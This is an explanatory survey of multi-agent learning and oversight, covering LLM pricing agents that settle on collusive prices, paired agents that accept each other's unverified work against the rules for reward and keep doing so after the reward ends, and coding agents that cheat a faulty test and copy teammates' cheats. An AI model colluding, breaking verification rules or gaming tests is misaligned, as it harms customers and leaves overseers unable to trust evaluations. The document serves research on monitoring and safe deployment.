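If every agent had low regret, average joint play would at least approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), Park and colleagues tested language models in standard online learning problems and repeated games, and found that pre-trained models can still have linear regret, meaning that average regret per round doesn't fall to zero. For example, an agent that always picks the action with the best record has linear regret if the payoffs of two actions alternate so that its choice always earns 0 and the other action earns 1. Sticking to either action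 would earn about half a point more per round. They also designed a training objective that penalises regret directly, which suggests that models can be trained to achieve low regret even if ordinary training doesn't guarantee it.

Agents that keep prices high have substantial regret. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studies a four-firm market in which each firm earns 0.20 a period at the monopoly price. A firm that charged 1.50 while the others kept charging the monopoly price would earn 0.34. Regret treats the others' past prices as fixed, so firms that settle at the monopoly price have regret of at least 0.14 in every period. Forgoing the extra profit could be sensible if a price cut would start a price war, or simply a mistake if it wouldn't.

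### Thirty periods instead of 850,000

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language-model agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. The agents didn't know the demand function, and their instructions didn't mention collusion or retaliation. Pairs of agents still reached prices above the competitive level, and according to Lee they did so within a few dozen periods.

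Small changes to the instructions affected the prices the agents settled on. When the instructions included an extra emphasis on long-run profit, profits came close to the monopoly level. When they instead included a note that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. The researchers also reset some runs and replaced an agent's written reasoning with text from other runs about avoiding price wars. This raised prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the reason the agents priced high.

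Lee's market had four firms, a single-round equilibrium price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The agents used the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning set to a minimum. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 periods. Lee counted a run as settled if prices changed in at most 5 of the last 50 periods. The table shows six of the eleven combinations.

| Models running the four firms | Average profit gain | Average price | Runs that settled |
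|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude only** | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| **Gemini only** | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| **DeepSeek only** | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| **GPT only** | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| **Two Gemini, two Claude** | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| **One of each** | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

Most runs that settled did so within about 30 periods. The GPT firms' profits were low because their prices usually drifted so high that customers stopped buying, not because of competition. Their prices never settled, and two GPT firms were enough to keep most mixed markets from settling as well.

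Much of this behaviour seems to come from the models' training. Every Gemini firm opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. Prices then fell for a while and stopped, but in four runs Gemini firms stayed at 3.00, where each earned less than half the single-round equilibrium profit. One firm could have earned about 14 times as much in a single period by cutting its price to 2.00. The agents nevertheless described the outcome as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

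The agents also did little to deter price cuts. After period 30, when a competitor newly undercut them, Gemini firms lowered their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude firms 18%. The agents converged quickly, but they mostly stopped adjusting before they had learned whether a lower price would increase their profit.

The outcome also depends on how the agents are set up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that some setups led to prices near the monopoly level, while in others prices converged to the single-round equilibrium.

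### Whether language models punish price cuts

Tran and Yu also tested language models with forced price cuts. Of nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished the cuts, although several models wrote about price wars or retaliation. GPT-5.2 matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a firm maximising its current profit would have matched about 37% of it. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

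In another test, the researchers multiplied all the money amounts by ten, which leaves every equilibrium the same in relative terms. Six of the seven agents still changed their relative prices, which suggests that they were responding to particular numbers and not to the market.

Fish and colleagues found that an agent's price tended to follow its competitor's previous price, which is consistent with punishment. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent instructed to care only about the current period, so the correlation is weak evidence of punishment.

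Tran and Yu also trained small language models with reinforcement learning, which changes the models' parameters. One model trained against a tit-for-tat opponent, which copied the model's last price. The model learned to keep its price high, but its training never included an opponent that cut first. Another model trained against an opponent that kept undercutting the monopoly price, and it learned to match the cuts.

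When the researchers paired each trained model with a copy of itself, both pairs looked the same on price and profit, charging about twice their cost and earning about 1.5 times the equilibrium profit. In the first pair, neither copy responded when the other cut its price by 10%, so the cut was profitable. In the second, the other copy matched the cut in full and the cut lost money, although this happened in only four of nine training runs. Even then, cuts of up to 5% were profitable, so the pair wasn't quite in equilibrium.

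A price war would have deterred the cheating opponent and earned more than matching its cuts, but none of the language models discovered this unaided. In each of the nine training runs, the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses. When the researchers forced it to try price wars more often, it learned to use them, though mostly only in situations similar to the forced ones. Q-learners, which try every price, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but needed 30 times as much experience as the language models. With the same amount of experience, they found it in only one of 50 runs. A language model's existing tendencies can therefore speed up its learning but also keep it from finding a better strategy.

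### Rule-breaking that outlasts its reward

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied what happens when incentives change after agents have settled on a behavior. Two agents checked each other's programming work over a series of episodes. The rules allowed an agent to accept the other's work only after reading its complete log. The logs were too long to send, so the agents should have rejected everything. But correct verdicts earned points and the work was usually sound, so accepting earned more points than rejecting. Cahyono called an episode collusive if both agents accepted.

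After a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued from that point under different conditions, using 15 histories for each of three models. When the agents were told that the reward had stopped, both still accepted in 56% of episodes for GPT-6 Luna, 100% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Erasing both agents' memories at the same point ended the behavior in every case.

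When only one agent's memory was erased and the reward had stopped, that agent, the newcomer, never accepted, but its partner still accepted in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts. When the reward continued, joint acceptance usually returned, even if the newcomer was a different model. For GPT-6 Luna, it returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents started afresh.

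Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners lost most of their profit gain when they met new partners, because each learner's strategy depended on its original partner's. Here an agent could learn that accepting earned a reward whatever its partner did, so it had less to relearn. The first stage looks like ordinary learning from reward. After the reward stopped, the agents had no payoff to learn from and mostly continued a practice recorded in their memories.

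The agents could still respond to a relevant change. When Cahyono made it possible to send complete logs and planted faulty work, the agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

### Cheating that spreads by example

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how agents copy one another. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and their instructions forbade cheating. In the first experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

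Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, but rejection did little to prevent cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat.

Vaid gives two possible explanations for why agents copy an accepted cheat. Agents may take the acceptance as permission, or the cheat may show them a method they would not otherwise have used. Agents that treat acceptance as evidence of what works are learning from others' experience, but this doesn't explain why so many copied a rejected cheat, which looks more like imitation. Training also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

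Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round afterwards, and 30% did three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

This resembles the way one patient player can spread an action through a population, but in that coordination game an action benefited a player more when others used it too. Here a neighbour's cheating didn't change whether an agent's own code would pass, so the spread wasn't a series of best responses to what the neighbours did. It also depended heavily on the task, since every agent followed the rule on a second programming problem.

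## Whether slow convergence makes oversight harder

In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, the share that cheated was still rising when the experiment ended. An overseer who checked only the first round after the planted cheat would have found about a third as much cheating as there was three rounds later. This illustrates a more general worry about agents that learn together:

1. Agents act, with real effects, before their behaviour settles.
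2. Their behaviour during that time differs from their settled behaviour.
3. Tests made during that time therefore mislead overseers about what will follow.
4. A longer transition therefore means more unsupervised harm.

Good evidence supports the first three claims, at least in some systems. But the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because a slow transition can also postpone something worse.

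### Acting before settling

Agents are usually put to use before they have finished learning. German petrol stations with pricing software served drivers for about a year before their margins rose. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes agents that affected outside systems during testing. Letting agents settle in simulation first doesn't always remove the problem. When Calvano and colleagues gave settled pricing programs new partners, the programs lost most of their extra profit and had to learn again.

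The number of steps agents need to converge is a poor guide to how long people have to react, because the time per step varies. Two million steps take 23 days at one step a second and 228 years at one step an hour. Overseers work in days, months or years, so convergence that mathematicians call slow can finish before anyone checks on the agents.

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten language-model agents. The agents could vote on rules, trade, steal and set fire to buildings, and they died if they ran out of energy. Roles, rules and starting conditions were the same in every town, and only the models differed. All ten agents died within four days in the town run by Grok 4.1 Fast, while all ten survived in the town run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, where no crimes were recorded. The researchers work for the company that built the platform.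 They report one representative run per town, though they say repeated runs had similar overall outcomes.

These agents adapted through their memories and surroundings, not by updating their parameters, so the towns aren't a direct test of the learning rules in earlier sections. But the towns do show that a group can suffer irreversible losses long before an observer could tell whether it had settled.

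### Better or worse than settled behaviour

A system's designers may have checked only how it behaves in equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) gives the example of second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Automated bidders that learn may never settle on this strategy, and the auction then doesn't work as designed.

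Behaviour isn't always worse during the transition. In *Emergence World*, crimes in the town run by Gemini 3 Flash accumulated at a nearly constant rate for all 15 days, so the later days were about as harmful as the early ones. In a mixed town, where the agents ran on four different models, crimes accumulated quickly and then levelled off, so the early days were the most harmful. Only three agents there were alive at the end, which may partly explain why crime stopped.

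In other systems the harm comes later. *AI-Farol* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) simulated ten customers who decide each round whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. It paired four kinds of customer with four kinds of bar, some of which learned what price to charge, and ran each of the 16 pairings for 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds. In at least four pairings, the 1,000-round run looked qualitatively different from shorter runs.

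The table shows two pairings in which the customers used multiplicative weights, a no-regret rule. In one, the bar never changed its price, and in the other, it set prices by Q-learning. Total welfare is the customers' enjoyment minus the bar's costs, so subtracting the bar's profit from it gives the customers' net gain.

| Average per round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
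| **Fixed price: customers attending** | 4.70 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| **Fixed price: total welfare** | 37.9 | 5.9 | −0.3 |
| **Learning bar: customers attending** | 5.46 | 7.89 | 8.56 |
| **Learning bar: bar's profit** | 15.9 | 36.0 | 49.0 |
| **Learning bar: total welfare** | 43.9 | 46.8 | 42.1 |
| **Learning bar: customers' net gain** | 28.0 | 10.8 | −6.9 |

A regulator who tested the learning bar for ten rounds would conclude that customers benefited. Over 1,000 rounds, however, customers lost money on average, while the bar's profit tripled.

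Polenakis and colleagues conclude that several pairings were still changing at round 1,000, which may overstate how long the changes lasted. They attribute the smaller spread of results in longer runs to averaging over a longer sample, which suggests that each figure is an average over the whole run. If so, the fixed-price bar had about 95 visits in the first 100 rounds and only about five in the next 900, so it would have been nearly empty, and settled, long before the end. The learning bar did keep changing, since its profit would have averaged about 38 a round between rounds 11 and 100 and 50 after that. The simulations used only ten random seeds per pairing, so the exact figures are uncertain.

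### Two million steps of cooperation

The clearest evidence that agents can look settled when they aren't comes from the prisoner's dilemma. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) simulated two Q-learners with the usual payoffs, including 3 each if both cooperate and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. Each agent chose an action with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ is its estimate of the action's long-run value. The discount factor was 0.8 and the learning rate was 0.01.

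In one run, the agents started with cooperation probabilities of 90% and 70% and soon seemed to settle into mutual cooperation, which lasted about two million steps. Then cooperation broke down, and after another apparently stable phase the agents began to oscillate indefinitely. The agents had no memory of earlier moves, so neither could punish the other for defecting, and mutual cooperation was never an equilibrium.

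It lasted so long because a Q-learner updates its estimate for an action only when it takes that action. While both agents cooperate, each one's estimate for cooperating approaches $3/(1-0.8) = 15$. Defecting against a cooperator would pay 5 now, so the correct estimate for defecting is $5 + 0.8\times15 = 17$. An agent that knew this would usually defect. But suppose its estimate for defecting is still only 2, because it has hardly ever tried it. The probability that it defects is then

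$$\frac{1}{1+e^{15-2}} \approx 0.0000023,$$

or about once in 440,000 steps. When it does defect, the estimate moves 1% of the way from 2 to 17, which makes the next defection about 16% more likely. For a very long time nothing seems to happen. Then defections become frequent enough to correct the estimate quickly, and the agent's behaviour changes.

The same delay also causes the later oscillation. An agent that nearly always defects rarely updates its estimate for cooperating, so the estimate lags behind changes in the other agent's behaviour. By the time it catches up, the agents have begun to swap roles, and the other agent's estimate then lags in the same way. Goll and colleagues found that at this level of experimentation, the agents could settle if the discount factor was below about 0.75. Above that, almost any difference between their starting points led to oscillation or, for discount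 factors close to 1, to other unstable behaviour.

Earlier mathematical models did not capture this. They assumed that agents update every estimate at every step and predicted that the agents would settle within a few hundred steps. Leslie and Collins's individual Q-learning roughly satisfies that assumption because it makes larger updates for rarer actions. Learning from large batches of experience has a similar effect. Goll and colleagues think such changes leave the underlying problem in place, since each agent still faces an environment that changes as the other learns.

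Calvano and colleagues' test required 100,000 periods without a change. Goll and colleagues' cooperating agents could have passed a test like this many times, but they never stopped experimenting, so a rare action could still change what they did. The test was more reasonable for Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs, because their experimenting eventually almost ended.

### Tests that end too early

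Language-model agents can also pass a short test and fail later. In the simulation *GovSim*, these agents share a resource that collapses if they take too much. A standard test lasts 12 rounds. *Theory of Scene* (2026) extended it to 120 rounds to compare methods of getting the agents to coordinate, including a new one. In the fishing scenario, the new method kept the stock healthy until the agents had nothing to gain from preserving it, while the stock collapsed earlier under two rival methods. The new method did much worse in a harder scenario about pollution, where half its runs had collapsed by round 28. Many of those runs would have passed a 12-round test. This can happen even if the agents learn nothing new, because a small risk of taking too much in each round adds up when one mistake is irreversible.

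Testing agents before they have seen one another's work can also mislead an overseer. When Vaid gave agents in large teams an empty record of past submissions, 2 of 159 cheated. In the networks, where agents could see their neighbours' work, the share that cheated reached 30%. The models' parameters stayed the same throughout, so checking the models for changes would have found nothing.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that this kind of failure is to be expected. In a static evaluation, the test situations don't depend on the policy being tested. In real use, people, institutions and other programs respond to the policy, and their responses change the situations it faces. The paper is a position paper, so it explains why a gap between evaluation and real use should exist but doesn't measure its size.

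Early tests can sometimes be useful, though. Akkil and colleagues could see the differences between their towns within the first week. They treat this as a sign that early warning may be possible, but they didn't predict the outcomes, and a week would have been too late for the town that died out in four days. In *AI-Farol*, customers who followed a simple rule of thumb attended at nearly the same rate in runs of every length. Early tests are more misleading for some agents than for others, and an overseer may not know beforehand how misleading a test will be.

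### A simple model of harm

Even if all of this is true, a longer transition might reduce total harm. The following model is an illustration, not an estimate for any real system. Suppose overseers step in at time $D$ and the transition lasts $L$, which is less than $D$. The agents cause harm $a$ per period before they settle and $b$ per period afterwards. Total harm before the overseers act is

$$H = aL + b(D-L) = bD + (a-b)L .$$

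If $D$ is fixed, a longer transition raises total harm only if $a$ is greater than $b$. If the agents do harm faster once they have settled, slower learning reduces the total. If they haven't settled by the time the overseers act, total harm is $aD$, and a longer transition doesn't change it.

Suppose two shops' pricing programs are learning to collude. Customers overpay by a total of 2 a day while the programs learn and 10 a day once they settle. A regulator steps in on day 400. If the programs take 100 days to settle, customers lose $2\times100 + 10\times300 = 3{,}200$. If they take 300 days, customers lose $2\times300 + 10\times100 = 1{,}600$, or half as much.

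This assumes that the regulator acts on day 400 either way. Suppose instead that it can recognise collusion only from settled prices and needs 300 days of them to build a case. With the slower programs, it acts on day 600, and customers lose $2\times300 + 10\times300 = 3{,}600$. The slow transition now costs them more because it delays the regulator's action as much as it delays the collusion.

In general, if each extra period of transition delays the overseers by $k$ periods, it changes total harm by

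$$a - b + kb .$$

A slower transition therefore increases harm if $k$ is greater than $1 - a/b$. In the example this threshold is 0.8, so the longer transition is worse for customers if each extra day delays the regulator by more than 0.8 days.

A slow transition could delay detection in at least two ways. Overseers might decide that the agents have settled and stop watching, as they could have done during the two million steps of cooperation. They might also miss a gradual change because they compare each week only with the one before. If an alarm ignores weekly price rises below 2%, prices that rise by 1.5% a week will be about 35% higher after 20 weeks without setting it off. Comparing prices with a fixed starting point would catch this rise and make the delay much shorter.

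The model leaves out three complications. Harm may build up gradually instead of jumping from $a$ to $b$. The profits of Calvano and colleagues' programs, for example, rose long before the programs settled. The speed of learning may also affect which equilibrium the agents reach, and therefore the value of $b$. Finally, some harm is permanent. If a fishery can collapse only during the transition, a longer transition makes collapse more likely, even if average harm per period is low.

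### The case for slow learning

The strongest evidence that speed can be the problem comes from financial markets. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues cite later studies which found that high-speed trading programs didn't cause the crash but made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances. They argue that competition pushes firms to use programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them, leaving those people little chance to react when a feedback loop starts. The same loop would have been easier to stop if it had run more slowly.

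Agents that settle quickly on a bad equilibrium may also be harder to oversee. Lee's language-model pricing agents mostly settled within about 30 periods. If they changed prices every hour, this would take little more than a day, and they would do harm at the settled rate for almost all of a year-long investigation. Trivedi and colleagues argue that firms can change an AI system in days, while laws and working habits take months or years to follow. By then, escaping a bad equilibrium may be difficult or impossible because people and infrastructure have come to depend on it. Their argument rests on economic theory and past technologies, but it applies to any system in which $b$ is large and $D$ depends on institutions.

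Speeding up learning to shorten the transition can also stop agents from settling at all. In matching pennies, optimistic gradient learners spiral outward if their steps are too large, and Leonardos and colleagues' agents did not settle consistently when their learning rate was ten times higher. Polenakis and colleagues similarly claim that customers and bars tend towards equilibrium when they learn slowly and towards oscillation when they learn fast. Their simulations didn't vary the learning rates, so they don't test this claim.

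No-regret learning has a guarantee that holds even if the other agents never settle, but it doesn't make the transition safe, because it limits only the learner's own losses. A pricing program can have low regret while its customers pay far too much, because their losses aren't part of its payoff. The guarantee also limits the learner's losses only relative to its alternatives, so an agent can lose money without regret if those alternatives would have lost just as much. In *AI-Farol*, the customers of the learning bar had falling regret in a 300-round run, although customers in the longest runs lost money on average.

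Finally, some agents never settle, so the length of the transition isn't a useful measure for them. If two agents follow a regular cycle, an overseer who has watched a full cycle knows roughly what to expect. If their behaviour is chaotic, the overseer may have to rely on averages and limits. Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic learning dynamics in the most advanced AI systems as of early 2025. But they point out that small outside changes, such as the arrival of new agents, can suddenly alter how a whole system behaves. A group that is often disturbed like this may spend most of its time in transition, so overseers can't just plan to wait until the transition ends.

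### Checking whether agents have settled

A long period without a change in behaviour is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems. If behaviour has a fixed chance $p$ of changing at each step, and overseers see no change in $n$ steps, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that $p$ is below about $3/n$. After 100,000 steps without a change, the average wait for one could still be as short as about 33,000 steps. Even this estimate is too optimistic for Goll and colleagues' agents, because each rare defection made the next one more likely.

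Goll and colleagues recommend tracking all of the agents' estimates, not just their behaviour, because some may drift while behaviour looks constant. But an estimate may stay the same either because it is correct or because the agent hasn't taken the relevant action for a long time, so overseers should also record when each estimate last changed.

An overseer can get more information by forcing an agent to take a rare action, as Tran and Yu did with price cuts. Forcing one of the cooperating Q-learners to defect would have shown that it earned 5 instead of 3 and that the other agent didn't respond. The overseer could then have concluded that cooperation wasn't an equilibrium, without waiting two million steps. A copy of the system is best for this test, because each forced action can teach the agents something and make the change in behavior happen sooner.

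Rudd-Jones and colleagues' stability measures describe only the path the agents have followed so far, so they may miss a change that depends on an action no agent has taken yet. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*, still lists how to monitor and stabilise such systems as an open question.

### Testing groups repeatedly

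The simplest improvement is to test the same group for several lengths of time, as Polenakis and colleagues did. If the results at 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds disagree, the shortest test is a poor guide to later behavior. Agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because the cooperating Q-learners would have given similar results at 10,000, 100,000 and a million steps.

Overseers can also record when each run fails, not just whether it does. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes this kind of time-to-failure analysis to separate early risks from late ones. The share of surviving runs that fail in each round is the useful measure. If this share is falling, the agents may be past the most dangerous period. If it is rising, more failures could come later even when the overall pass rate is good.

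Long tests are expensive, so evaluators can run only a few. *Transect* (2026) identifies this problem in current evaluations of AI agents. After ten runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 26%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 runs without a failure. *Transect* also warns that a final score does not show what happened during a run, such as abandoned strategies or attempts to cheat the test, and these may be the earliest signs of change.

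The tests need to include other agents that adapt. Trivedi and colleagues call this dynamic evaluation, and they acknowledge that no current method meets all their requirements for it. Evaluators have to decide how the other agents learn, how far they anticipate one another, and which equilibrium the test should approximate. If evaluators choose the wrong agents, the test could be as misleading as one that includes no other agents.

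### Slowing agents down

Hammond and colleagues suggest rules for safety-critical systems, including enforced pauses, a return to earlier strategies when behaviour crosses a threshold, and limits on how many agents interact. For the most important systems, regulators might also limit the size and frequency of learning updates, or control whether agents update together. Hammond and colleagues have not tested these measures on advanced AI agents, though authorities did temporarily halt trading during the flash crash.

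A limit on updates bounds how much a program's behaviour can change between checks. If a program may update once a day and change any action's probability by at most one percentage point each time, no probability can shift by more than seven points between weekly reviews. The limit also makes the transition longer. Under the harm model, this is worthwhile if settled behaviour is worse and reviewers catch it in time. If the transition itself is the dangerous part, as it may have been in the mixed town, the limit prolongs the danger.

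These limits don't affect learning outside the model's parameters, such as the spread of cheating in Vaid's networks. Controlling what agents see and remember was more effective. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds instead of 30%. In another experiment, among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, not much more than the 32% among agents that started with an empty record.

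Returning an agent to an earlier strategy may also fail, since that strategy may have worked only because of what the other agents were doing at the time. If one firm restores last month's pricing program while its competitors keep their current ones, the restored program faces behavior it was never trained on, and the programs begin adapting to each other again. Restoring every agent at once avoids this, but requires someone with the authority to do it.

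*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, therefore distinguishes systems by who governs them. A single organisation that runs all the agents can pause or reset them all. Organisations that share a platform need to agree on rules. The open internet has no central authority, and a firm there can slow its own agents but not anyone else's. The two competing shops are in this position unless a regulator or a shared marketplace sets limits for both.

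### Starting with low stakes

Staged deployment reduces the harm from a transition without changing its length. Suppose agents do 10 units of harm a day for the 100 days before they settle. If they first run on 5% of the business, and harm falls in proportion, they do 50 units of harm during the transition instead of 1,000. Overseers can see what the agents settle on before deciding whether to expand.

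Starting with a small trial works only if the agents settle during it and behave the same way when it grows. If a trial of the cooperating Q-learners had ended after a million steps, overseers would have approved them halfway through their cooperative phase. Expansion also introduces new partners and more agents, either of which can start another transition. Expanding in several steps is therefore safer, with the forced-action and long-run tests repeated after each step and the option to go back. Irreversible actions, such as using up a shared resource, should stay outside the agents' control until the later stages.
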